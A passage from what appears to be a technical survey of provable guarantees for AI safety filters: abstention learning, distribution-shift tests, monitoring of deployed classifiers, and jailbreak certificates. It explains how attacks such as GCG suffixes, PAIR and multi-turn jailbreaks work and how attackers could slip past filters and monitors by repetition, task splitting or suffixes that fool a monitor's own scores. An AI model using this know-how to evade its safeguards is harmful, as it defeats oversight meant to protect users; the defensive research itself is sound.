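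Testers can also choose their tests to shrink the disagreement region as fast as possible. If a threshold lies between 0 and 1, ten tests that each halve the remaining gap reduce it to less than 0.001, while random testing would take about 2,000 tests on average. *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2012) uses this connection between abstaining and choosing examples to prove an exponential reduction in the number of labeled examples needed to learn linear classifiers on mixtures of normal distributions.

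These conclusions depend on knowing what kind of rule the failures follow. If failures depend on a prompt's wording as well as the conversation's length, a clever prompt might succeed on the first turn. Repeated sampling also complicates the labels, because a tester who tries each prompt once will usually record "holds" for a prompt that works only occasionally.

The theory fits open-ended generation much less well. A request can have many acceptable answers, and whether an answer is harmful may depend on who is asking and what they already know. A filter that classifies finished answers as harmful or harmless makes the problem binary again, but the guarantee then covers each verdict separately. An attacker could split a dangerous task into questions whose answers are each harmless on their own, then combine the answers even if the filter classified every one correctly.

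## Guarantees that use the inputs seen in deployment

A reliable learner decides where to abstain before any deployment inputs arrive, so it must abstain on every input whose answer the training data don't determine. For flexible hypothesis classes, that can be nearly every input. An operator who sees the incoming inputs, even without knowing the right answers, can abstain only where enough doubtful inputs arrive for mistakes to matter.

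### Why unlabelled inputs help

Suppose a filter gives each request a score between 0 and 1, and the harmful requests are those whose scores fall in some unknown interval. The developer has 10,000 labelled requests, all of them harmless. A short harmful interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training scores, so the data don't determine the label of any new request. A filter that labels everything harmless lets through every harmful request from attackers who find the interval, while one that abstains whenever the data don't determine the label refuses every new request.

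If 10,000 new requests arrive, the filter abstains in every gap that contains more than 100 of them and labels the remaining requests harmless. The harmful interval must lie within a single gap, because it contains no training score. If that gap contains more than 100 requests, the filter abstains there and makes no mistakes. Otherwise, the filter is wrong on at most those 100 requests, or 1% of the traffic, whatever the attackers send.

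Ordinary users lose little because few gaps can be crowded. Fewer than 100 gaps can each contain more than 100 requests, and an average gap holds about 0.01% of the evaluation distribution, so the crowded gaps together cover at most about 1% of it, or roughly 6% if attackers deliberately fill the widest ones. Goldwasser and colleagues use intervals to illustrate their method, and note that no algorithm can learn even this simple class for arbitrary pairs of distributions without unlabelled deployment inputs.

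### PQ learning and the Rejectron algorithm

PQ learning, named after the letters that Goldwasser and colleagues use for the two distributions, turns this idea into a general requirement. The learner receives $n$ labelled examples from $P_{\text{eval}}$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs from $P_{\text{dep}}$. It outputs a filter $f$ and a set $S$ of inputs that the filter will answer. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, they must satisfy

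$$\Pr_{x \sim P_{\text{eval}}}[x \notin S] \;+\; \Pr_{x \sim P_{\text{dep}}}[x \in S \text{ and } f(x) \ne f^*(x)] \;\le\; \varepsilon,$$

where $f^*$ is the true rule. This has to hold for every pair of distributions and every true rule in the class.

The first term limits abstention on $P_{\text{eval}}$ because no limit on abstention in deployment can hold for every attacker, since attackers may send only inputs that the filter should refuse. The abstention rate in deployment is at most the rate on $P_{\text{eval}}$ plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. Abstention is also limited on familiar inputs. If the filter abstains on 1% of $P_{\text{eval}}$, its abstentions on inputs that are at most 5 times as likely in deployment as under $P_{\text{eval}}$ (a density ratio of 5 or less) make up at most 5% of deployment traffic.

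Goldwasser and colleagues meet the requirement with an algorithm called Rejectron:

1. Train a filter $f$ that fits all the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a second rule $c$ that agrees with $f$ on every labelled example but disagrees with it on as many of the arriving inputs as possible.
3. If $c$ and $f$ disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the arriving inputs, abstain wherever they differ, and return to step 2 with the inputs that remain.
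4. Otherwise stop, and let $f$ answer the remaining inputs.

The true rule also fits every labelled example, so if $f$ answered more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the arriving inputs wrongly, the true rule would qualify as $c$ and the algorithm would not have stopped. Each round removes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. Rejectron never abstains on a labelled example, so with enough examples it rarely abstains on new inputs from $P_{\text{eval}}$.

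Step 2 needs only an ordinary training run. The learner gives each remaining input the opposite of $f$'s label, weights the original examples very heavily, and trains on both sets together. The proof assumes that training finds whichever rule in the class makes the fewest errors. Finding that rule is computationally hard even for some simple classes.

### When the attacker knows the filter

The guarantee survives an attacker with complete knowledge, because the learner makes its last choice after the attacker has moved. First the learner trains $f$. Then $n$ ordinary inputs arrive from $P_{\text{eval}}$. The attacker knows the training data, the true rule, the filter, the ordinary inputs and the algorithm's code, and may replace any number of the inputs with anything at all. Only then does the learner choose $S$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$,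 whatever the attacker does, the filter is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon^*$ of the batch and abstains on at most a share $\varepsilon^*$ of the original inputs, where

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

and $d$ is the VC dimension. The attacker can work out in advance which inputs Rejectron will refuse in any given batch, because the algorithm uses no randomness. But an attacker who repeats one of the filter's errors thousands of times also gives Rejectron a reason to abstain there.

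This protection requires much more data than ordinary learning. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error rate is $\sqrt{d/n}$ instead of $d/n$, so with $d = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$ it is 10% instead of 1%. With the constants included, reducing $\varepsilon^*$ to 1% requires about 53 million labelled examples and as many deployment inputs.

The interval example shows where the square root comes from. If the filter abstains only in gaps with more than $k$ requests, it may be wrong on a share $k/n$ of the traffic. Up to $n/k$ gaps can have more than $k$ requests, and each holds about $1/n$ of $P_{\text{eval}}$, so the filter may also abstain on a share $1/k$ of ordinary inputs. Lowering $k$ reduces the mistakes but increases the abstentions, and the two bounds are equal when $k = \sqrt{n}$.

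No algorithm can avoid this in general, because for some classes the expected sum of mistakes and false abstentions is at least a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs. If an attacker chooses a batch of $m$ inputs, the lower bound becomes a constant times $\sqrt{d/\min(m, n)}$, so having more than $m$ labelled examples doesn't lower it further.

The guarantee weakens further when no rule in the class is perfect. Suppose the best available rule is wrong on a share $\eta$ of inputs under both distributions. Then no learner can guarantee that its error rate in deployment and its abstention rate on ordinary inputs are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 3.5% when $\eta = 1\%$. Rejectron comes close to this limit, but its guarantee would be of little use for a filter on a subject where even the best rule is often wrong.

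Kalai and Kanade avoid the $\sqrt{d/n}$ limit by minimising a combined penalty rather than limiting mistakes and abstentions separately. Each mistake adds 1 to the penalty, and each abstention adds a smaller fixed amount $\alpha$. Their algorithm chooses when to abstain by minimising the penalty under the worst case among all rules that fit the labelled data. If an attacker replaces a share $s$ of the batch, the average penalty is, with high probability, at most $\alpha s$ plus a term of order $d/n$. With $d = 100$ and a million examples, that term is about 0.4%, whereas $\varepsilon^*$ is 6.5%. If the penalty for an abstention is a tenth of that for a mistake and attackers replace 20% of the inputs, the average penalty is at most $0.02 + 0.004$, or 2.4% of the penalty for a mistake.

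### Experiments with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tried the approach on images of eight handwritten letters, with 56,000 lower-case images for training. They built two test sets of 48,000 images, each half ordinary and half unusual. In one set, the unusual half was capital letters. For the other, they found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing a single pixel imperceptibly in each copy.

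They used a very simple relative of Rejectron that trains a second classifier to tell deployment images from training images and rejects any image that looks clearly new. At a suitable threshold, it had a low error rate on the images it answered and rejected few ordinary letters, on both test sets. For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain but doesn't use deployment inputs. Its error rate was only 0.8% on the images it answered in the capitals test, but it failed on the repeated errors.

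The attack was easy to spot because thousands of nearly identical images form an obvious cluster. An attacker who collected many different misclassified images would have been a harder test.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Rejectron needs a training routine that may not exist in practice. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for algorithms that provably run fast, and let the learner reject all the deployment inputs at once instead of one by one. Testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, has two requirements, each of which must hold with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

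- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its filter has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on $P_{\text{dep}}$.
- Completeness: if $P_{\text{dep}}$ and $P_{\text{eval}}$ are the same, the learner accepts.

The learner may assume something about $P_{\text{eval}}$, for example that it is a normal distribution, but nothing about $P_{\text{dep}}$.

Their main method compares moments, which are averages of products of input coordinates. If any low-degree moment of the deployment inputs differs noticeably from its value under $P_{\text{eval}}$, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the labelled data and labels each deployment input by the polynomial's sign. Suppose the inputs are single numbers from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and mean square 1. If attackers replace 5% of them with the value 3, the mean becomes 0.15 and the mean square 1.4. In a batch of 10,000,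 the mean would rarely differ from 0 by more than 0.03 by chance, so the test detects the change.

Matching moments is enough because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If two polynomials nearly agree on $P_{\text{eval}}$ and the moments match, they nearly agree on $P_{\text{dep}}$ too. The proof uses an upper and a lower polynomial that are close together on average under $P_{\text{eval}}$. The true rule lies between them at every possible input, including inputs that only attackers would send.

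The number of moments grows quickly with their degree. An input of 4,096 numbers, such as a language model's internal representation of a request, has 8.4 million moments up to degree 2 and about 12 trillion up to degree 4. Klivans and colleagues also found faster methods for linear classifiers. If the boundary passes through the centre of the data, the running time is polynomial in the dimension and in $1/\varepsilon$.

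For some natural classes of rules, no fast TDS learner exists. Suppose requests have $d$ yes-or-no features, and adding a feature can make a harmless request harmful but never the reverse. Even when a perfect rule of this kind exists, any TDS learner with a target error of 10% or less needs at least $2^{0.04d}$ labelled examples or that many deployment inputs, once $d$ is large enough. With 1,000 features, that is about a trillion. The same bound applies when the harmful inputs form a convex region. Ordinary learning without a shift needs far fewer examples for both classes, so the extra examples are needed to certify the result on new inputs.

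### Errors that the inputs do not reveal

If no rule is perfect on both distributions, the guarantee also depends on $\lambda$, the lowest combined error that any single rule in the class achieves on the two. Klivans and colleagues prove that this dependence is unavoidable. Suppose the deployment inputs look exactly like the test inputs but every label has flipped. Because the inputs match, completeness requires the learner to accept, and a filter that was right on every test input is wrong on every deployment input. Here $\lambda$ is 100%, because any rule is wrong about each input either before or after the flip.

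The error bound can rise steeply with $\lambda$. The general theorem for moment matching guarantees an error rate of at most $32\lambda + \varepsilon$, which is $32\% + \varepsilon$ when $\lambda$ is 1%.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that nobody can generally estimate $\lambda$ without labels from deployment, but improves the part of the bound that an operator can measure. The shift multiaccuracy error of a filter $f$ is

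$$\text{SMAE}(f) = \sup_{g \in \mathcal{H}} \Big( P_{\text{dep}}(f \ne g) - R_{\text{eval}}(g) \Big),$$

which compares how often $f$ disagrees with each rule $g$ on the arriving inputs with how often $g$ is wrong on labelled ones. It requires no deployment labels. If $g^*$ is the rule with the lowest combined error, the same reasoning as in the earlier bound with $D_{\mathcal{H}}$ gives

$$R_{\text{dep}}(f) \le P_{\text{dep}}(f \ne g^*) + R_{\text{dep}}(g^*) \le \text{SMAE}(f) + \lambda.$$

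The standard guarantee for TDS learning also adds the lowest error rate that any rule achieves on $P_{\text{eval}}$. If one rule is best on both distributions and has a 2% error rate on each, the standard guarantee allows an error rate of up to $6\% + \varepsilon$. A learner that brings the new quantity down to $\varepsilon$ guarantees an error rate of at most $4\% + \varepsilon$.

### Neural networks and chosen tests

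Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended TDS learning to small neural networks that output a number, such as a harm score. Their learner computes features from both labelled and deployment inputs and rejects if the way the features vary together differs between the two groups. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, it runs in polynomial time if the training inputs are bounded and meet a further regularity condition. The results require no assumptions about the deployment inputs, but the correct outputs must be bounded, as a harm score between 0 and 1 is. For deeper sigmoid networks, the running time grows faster than any polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, and for networks with more general activation functions it grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$. Because the learner trains its own network, an operator can't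 use it to certify a finished language model.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without assumptions about either distribution, an efficient algorithm for rejecting whole batches gives an efficient algorithm for judging every input, and vice versa, even though rejecting a whole batch sounds much easier. To judge every input, the construction runs a TDS learner on the batch. If the learner accepts, its filter can answer every input. If it rejects, it has detected a difference between the two distributions, which the construction uses to divide the inputs into regions. The construction abstains in regions that contain almost only deployment inputs and uses the learner's filters in regions where the learner accepts.

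PQ learning linear classifiers without assumptions about the training distribution is at least as hard as a problem that researchers have failed to solve efficiently for decades. By the equivalence, so is TDS learning them. The same paper shows that a learner can PQ-learn linear classifiers efficiently, with no assumptions about either distribution, if it can choose inputs and ask for their labels before deployment. This resembles red teaming, where testers can choose any prompt and judge the answer, although a language model's failures are unlikely to follow a linear rule.

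### Monitoring deployed safety classifiers

Operators can watch a filter's traffic for signs of change without any of these guarantees. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this on four filters that label prompts as safe or unsafe. Two were small models fine-tuned for the task (DeBERTa and Text-Moderation), and two larger language models built as safety filters (Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma).

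Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one of five new kinds: paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish, harmful passages inside long texts, public jailbreaks, or harmful prompts with suffixes optimised to fool DeBERTa. The monitor compared the filter's latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200, and raised an alarm if the two distributions differed by more than a threshold. With 20 repetitions, this gave 800 streams.

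The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 streams with a change. Leong counted 694 of them, or 86.8%, as valid detections, excluding those where the alarm came before the change or also sounded on a matching unchanged stream. With the shorter window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. False alarm rates on unchanged streams ranged from 2% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa.

These streams switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which is far easier to notice than a few attacks among ordinary requests. In a simulation where the share of harmful prompts was constant, that share had to be 20% for the same monitor to detect the change at least 80% of the time, and detection took about 365 prompts. Another method, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a share of 4% after about 930 prompts, about 37 of them harmful.

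The monitor also raised more false alarms when Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including code and creative writing. The false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on representative traffic reduced it to 2.6%.

The most worrying result is that a monitor can miss the attacks that fool its filter. Leong took 22 prompts whose suffixes had fooled DeBERTa and streamed them through all four filters. DeBERTa's own monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because a successful attack gets a low harm score, just like a harmless prompt. Llama Guard, which the suffixes had not been designed to fool, gave most of the prompts high scores, and its monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. The runs reused the same 22 prompts, so they don't give a reliable detection rate, but any monitor that relies only on the attacked filter's scores would have the same problem.

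### Recalibrating after an alarm

Leong also tested whether a filter could recover after an alarm by using conformal prediction. This method gives each prompt a set of plausible labels and uses labelled calibration examples to decide how large the sets should be. If new prompts resemble the calibration examples, the set contains the true label at least as often as the operator chooses, such as 90% of the time. The filter answers when the set contains exactly one label and abstains otherwise.

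After a shift, the operator can reweight the calibration examples by their density ratios, which can be estimated by training a simple classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. The table gives the share of prompts whose prediction set contained the true label when paraphrased harmful prompts arrived.

| Filter | Before the shift | After the shift | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
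| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Reweighting failed for three of the filters because the classifier separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. It therefore scored every calibration example as extremely unlikely in deployment and gave them all the same minimum weight, which has the same effect as not reweighting.

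Compressing the filters' internal representations to 32 numbers before the comparison raised the share on public jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. But Leong did not measure how often the filters abstained. A filter that always lists both labels would score 100% while abstaining every time, so the gains may have come with many abstentions. The usual guarantee for conformal prediction also doesn't apply, because the calibration examples were all harmless, the new prompts were all labelled harmful, and the weights were rough estimates.

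### A test that has to run again

With PQ and TDS learning, the guarantee depends on a test that the operator runs during deployment, and a score fixed at release can't replace that test. A developer can promise before release that Rejectron will limit mistakes on any future batch if the true rule belongs to the class, but the share of traffic the filter answers depends on which inputs arrive. When a TDS learner accepts a batch, its guarantee extends to later inputs from the same distribution, but the operator has to test again if attackers change their method.

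The operator can also obtain labels for the refused inputs, a step the theorems leave out. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running an image detector daily and flagging its rejections for inspection. With a language model, testers could run the flagged prompts, judge the answers and add them to the test set, so that $P_{\text{eval}}$ keeps moving towards what attackers currently send.

A service with 50,000 requests a day needs 20 days to collect a batch of a million. Kalai and Kanade's method can answer new requests individually by substituting each one into a stored batch and running the algorithm again, but it assumes that the request comes from the same distribution as the stored ones. Late detection still helps against spam, because an operator can take down the images afterwards, but it helps much less when someone has already read the instructions for a weapon.

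These guarantees offer little protection against attackers who send few inputs, because Rejectron limits mistakes only as a share of the batch. With $d = 100$ and a batch of a million, $\varepsilon^*$ allows about 65,000 mistakes, so ten successful jailbreaks are well within the limit. A larger batch doesn't solve this, because the permitted number of mistakes, $\varepsilon^* n$, grows roughly as $\sqrt{dn}$. Testing each account separately increases the attacker's share of the batch, but a few dozen requests from one account are far too small a batch for the theorem.

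Attackers may also want the system to refuse. A TDS learner that compares moments is especially vulnerable to this. In the example with a standard normal distribution, replacing one input in a thousand with the value 100 raises the mean square from 1 to 11, and the learner rejects the whole batch. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by removing outliers first. Its algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average square is much too large on the arriving inputs, discards the region where the polynomial is largest, and repeats. The resulting TDS learners accept batches whose total variation distance from $P_{\text{eval}}$ is up to a constant times $\varepsilon$. The same technique gave the first PQ learners that run in time polynomial in the dimension, for a fixed target error and normally distributed training inputs.

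Refusing inputs one by one protects ordinary users better, but the protection weakens as attackers send more, because Rejectron's limit on false abstentions is also a share of the whole batch. If attackers send 900,000 of a million inputs, a limit of 6.5% lets the filter refuse 65,000 of the 100,000 ordinary requests. Users whose requests were rare in $P_{\text{eval}}$, such as speakers of a language that the developer hardly tested, have even less protection, because the algorithm can't distinguish a new group of customers from a new attack.

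## Certificates for language models and the attacks they cover

A certificate is a proved lower bound on correct or safe behaviour under stated assumptions. Rejectron's guarantee allows mistakes on a fraction of each batch, so it is little help when an attacker needs only one successful jailbreak. Some certificates for language models cover a single prompt and every small alteration of it, while others cover the average over a specified distribution of prompts.

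### Voting over altered copies

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier more stable by running it on many randomly altered copies of an input and taking a vote. Researchers developed it for images, where the alteration is random noise, and *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to prompts. The defence makes $N$ copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each (10%, for example), and runs the language model on every copy. A judge marks each answer as harmful or safe. If more than half the answers are harmful, the system returns one of those. Otherwise it returns a safe one.

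Let $\alpha$ be the probability that an altered copy of an attack gets a safe answer. The defence alters the copies independently, so the number of safe answers follows a binomial distribution, and the vote is safe with probability

$$\sum_{j \,\ge\, N/2} \frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\;\alpha^{j}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-j},$$

where $j$ is the number of safe answers.

With five copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, the probabilities of three, four and five safe answers are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which add up to 94%. If the attack survives most of the edits and $\alpha$ is only 0.4, the vote is safe 32% of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy. Adding copies widens the gap:

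| Copies | Safe vote if $\alpha = 0.8$ | Safe vote if $\alpha = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 17% |

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a simple condition for any defence of this type. The vote is safe with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ if

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}.$$

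For $\varepsilon = 5\%$, $\alpha$ must be at least 89% with 10 copies and 62% with 100. The required $\alpha$ never falls below 50%, however many copies are used. Lin and colleagues try to raise $\alpha$ by correcting or paraphrasing each copy after the random edits, but $\alpha$ still depends on the attack.

The formula also applies to only a single attempt. The system draws new copies each time a prompt is sent, so if the vote is safe 94% of the time, an attacker who sends the same prompt 20 times has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

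### How fragile an attack must be

To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack consists of a harmful request followed by a suffix, and that it fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of the suffix change. They call this a simplification, but they had some evidence for it. GCG is an automated attack that appends a mostly meaningless string to a request. It succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2, two old open models. When the defence used more than six copies and random character swaps, both rates fell below 1%. A version of GCG aimed at a stand-in for the defence did no better.

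The defence was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request in ordinary language until another complies, and only halved its success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. This is probably because changing a few letters seldom changes what a sentence means.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that even GCG has no sharp breaking point. On Llama 2, its success rate after $i$ changed characters was roughly $0.292\,e^{-0.376i} + 0.013$, which never falls below 1.3%. They therefore assume only that once at least $k$ characters of the suffix have changed, the attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This gives

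$$\alpha \ge (1 - \varepsilon) \cdot \Pr(\text{at least } k \text{ suffix characters change}).$$

In the paper's example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24 at random. The fitted curve drops below 5% at six characters, so $k = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. At least six changes land in the suffix 98% of the time, which makes $\alpha$ at least 93%. The voting formula then gives a safe result more than 99.99% of the time with ten copies.

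That number is too optimistic if some attacks survive the edits more often than others. The assumption is about a single suffix, but the curve averages over attacks generated from 500 harmful requests. An average of 5% could mean that every attack survives the edits 5% of the time, in which case voting stops nearly all of them. It could also mean that 5% of attacks survive every time. Voting can't stop those attacks, so an attacker who found them would use only them.

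Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, and they warn that the fitted numbers apply only to the model and attack they came from. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off at a higher value.

### Certificates for a limited number of edits

Another approach assumes a limit on how much the attacker can change, but nothing about why the attack works. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide all but a few randomly chosen pixels of an image, classify what is left, and take a vote over many copies. If a copy shows none of the pixels the attacker altered, it is identical to the copy of the original image with the same pixels hidden, and gets the same label. So the share of votes for any label can change by at most the probability that a copy shows an altered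 pixel.

The same argument works for a filter that reads prompts, with tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) in place of pixels. If a prompt has $n$ tokens, each copy shows $s$ of them, and the attacker replaces $r$, the share of votes changes by at most

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-r}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}.$$

With $n = 100$, $s = 10$ and $r = 3$, $\Delta$ is 27%. If the filter flags at least 78% of the copies of a harmful prompt, a majority will still be flagged after any three replacements. For a single replacement, $\Delta = s/n$, so certifying against even one requires hiding more than half the prompt.

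Hiding that much text makes a model much less useful. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hid random tokens of the user's message from Llama 3 8B, kept the surrounding template intact, and trained the model to recognise harmful requests from the remaining tokens. The model scored 68% on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, with nine-tenths of the tokens visible and 34% with one-tenth visible.

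Their main version shows the model 70% of the tokens. It reduced GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the paper reports that it is certified against an average of 14.6 token edits. The certificate is mistaken because the theorem states a weaker condition than its proof requires. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a copy shows none of the replaced tokens. The proof requires the winning label's lead over the runner-up to exceed $2(1 - \rho)$, but the theorem requires only $1 - 2\rho$. With 70% of tokens visible, $\rho$ is at most 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 140 percentage points. That is impossible, so the correct condition certifies nothing. The weaker condition would certify at most seven replacements, even if all 100,000 sampled copies agreed. The fall in GCG's success rate doesn't depend on the theorem, but it is an ordinary test result rather than a guarantee.

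Valid certificates are much smaller. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certified safety detectors that check randomly altered copies of a prompt. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, a detector based on GPT-4o was certified against 2.02 token changes on average. One based on Llama 3 8B reached 6.41, but only for changes within a padded region reserved for a suffix. Chen and colleagues prove that these guarantees are the largest possible when the share of flagged copies is the only thing known about a detector, because any larger guarantee would be false for some detector with that share.

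A certificate limited to two-token changes covers a small alteration but not a reworded request. Unlike a reliability radius, it doesn't show that the detector's answer is right.

The certificate is still useful because failed attacks on a randomised defence are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues built an attack that reduced most of the deterministic defences they tested to nearly 0% robustness. Against the randomised ones, the same attack with a 20-token suffix left robustness above 60%. Twenty tokens are enough to make a harmful request look safe to a detector, so the researchers think the randomness mostly kept the attack from finding weaknesses that were still there. Worst-case robustness lies between the certificate's lower bound and the attack's upper bound, which are far apart for these defences.

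### Certificates for a stated distribution

A developer can also certify a model's average failure rate by specifying a distribution of prompts, drawing independent samples from it, and computing an exact binomial confidence interval. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing such distributions. In one example, each point in a network is a harmful question, links join questions with similar meanings, and a random path through the network becomes a conversation with the model.

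The result is a bound on $R_{\text{eval}}$, like a red-team score with a confidence interval, except that the program specifies $P_{\text{eval}}$ exactly. Anyone who thinks real attackers would ask different questions can change the program and rerun the test.

Chaudhary and colleagues found, with 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when prompts are drawn from an adversarial distribution. Qwen-VL, a model that also reads images, gave incorrect or unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain.

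Proof of a high failure rate carries over to deployment more easily than proof of a low one. An attacker who can produce prompts from the tested distribution will succeed at least 24% of the time on average, and may do better by choosing among them. If the certificate had shown a failure rate of at most 1%, the attacker could have used other prompts.

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses the same statistics to choose a filter, which is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to block or allow each input. The developer sets the highest acceptable share of missed attacks, and the method searches for instructions that meet this limit while letting through as many harmless inputs as possible.

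The simpler of the two procedures uses training data to generate 20 sets of instructions. It then tests each set on separate attacks, with a stricter confidence level to account for the number of sets, and picks the most permissive one that passes. In four of twelve prompt-injection settings, no set passed. The other procedure revises the instructions in response to earlier results, and restricts access to the certification data so that the guarantee stays valid. It found certifiable instructions in all twelve settings.

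On new examples from the same datasets, every certified filter stayed within its limit. But strict limits could burden ordinary users by blocking harmless inputs. On a set of injections hidden in documents, one filter with a limit of 10% missed 2% of attacks but let through only 58% of harmless inputs. With a limit of 30%, it missed 20% and let through 86%.

Jawad and colleagues state that the certificate doesn't cover attackers who adapt, and that a change in the mix of attacks can invalidate it. The limit applies to the average over all attacks in the certification data, so a certified filter could still miss every attack from a small family.

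Jawad and colleagues tested one stronger attacker, who could send up to 100 variations of each attack and needed only one to get through. The filter with the 10% limit missed at most 7% of these attacks, while the miss rate reached 80% for two filters from ordinary prompt optimisers. This result is encouraging, but they note that the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

### An audit of the assumptions

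In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested whether the assumptions behind six defences hold for jailbreaks written in ordinary language. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including role-play and hypothetical scenarios, and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. For each defence, they wrote down in advance what results to expect if its assumption failed.

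Erase-and-Check, one of the six, has a particularly simple certificate. It deletes more and more of the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If an attack adds a suffix of limited length to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the defence catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches harmful requests without a suffix. The certificate doesn't cover prompts whose harmful intent is spread throughout, because deleting the end of such a prompt doesn't isolate a harmful request.

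The table gives the average attack success rate over the six models for the five defences that inspect single prompts.

| Defence | What it assumes about attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Changing a few characters of a suffix breaks them | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | They sit at the end of the prompt | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hiding words and having a model fill them in removes them | 10.7% |
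| Semantic Smoothing | Rewording breaks them | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Their text is statistically unusual | 11.5% |

None of the defences helped much. As predicted, Erase-and-Check gave the same success rate whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The perplexity test flagged no prompts as unusual in 3,000 records.

These averages depend mostly on two models, because the other four refused all 100 prompts without any defence. Phi-4's attack success rate rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM, and Pratap and colleagues conclude that the defence made it less safe. The evidence for this is weak, because the p-value is about 0.03 and the study made 30 such comparisons. Erase-and-Check, as described, can only block prompts, so it can't make a model comply more often. Yet DeepSeek-R1's attack success rate rose from 0% to 11% under it, so differences of that size may come from random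 variation or errors by the automated judge. There is better evidence that the defences produced no large, consistent improvement.

The sixth defence monitors whole conversations and is meant to stop them once evidence of harm accumulates. Attacks that spread a harmful goal over four turns succeeded in 42% of 6,000 conversations. The monitor raised an alarm in 12% of the successful attacks and in 15% of the other conversations, so an alarm did not indicate a successful attack. The original monitor had stopped 93% of attacks on its own benchmark. Its published description doesn't specify how to combine evidence across turns, so the audit had to choose a rule, and that choice may account for some of the failure.

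The attackers in the audit used jailbreak prompts that anyone could find online and did not try to adapt to any defence. The theorems behind SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check don't cover attacks of this kind, so the results don't contradict them. The results do show that a deployer who relied on those certificates would have had no protection from these attacks.

### Testing a certificate's linking assumption

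Unlike a red-team score, a certificate includes an explicit linking assumption that other people can test. A red-team score of 1% comes with no statement of which untested attacks it covers. SmoothLLM's guarantee covers attacks for which $\alpha$ is well above one half, and a developer can estimate $\alpha$ for any known jailbreak by running 100 altered copies and counting the safe answers. If only 40 are safe, the defence probably won't stop that attack, and using more copies will make the defence less effective against it.

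Testers can check the other assumptions in similar ways. For a certificate that covers two token changes, they can count the token changes between each successful jailbreak and the nearest prompt that the detector flags. For a filter certified on a mix of attacks, they can measure the missed-attack rate for each family of attacks, then track how the mix changes after release. Passing these checks supports an assumption only for the attacks tested, so the developer has to repeat them when a new kind of jailbreak appears.

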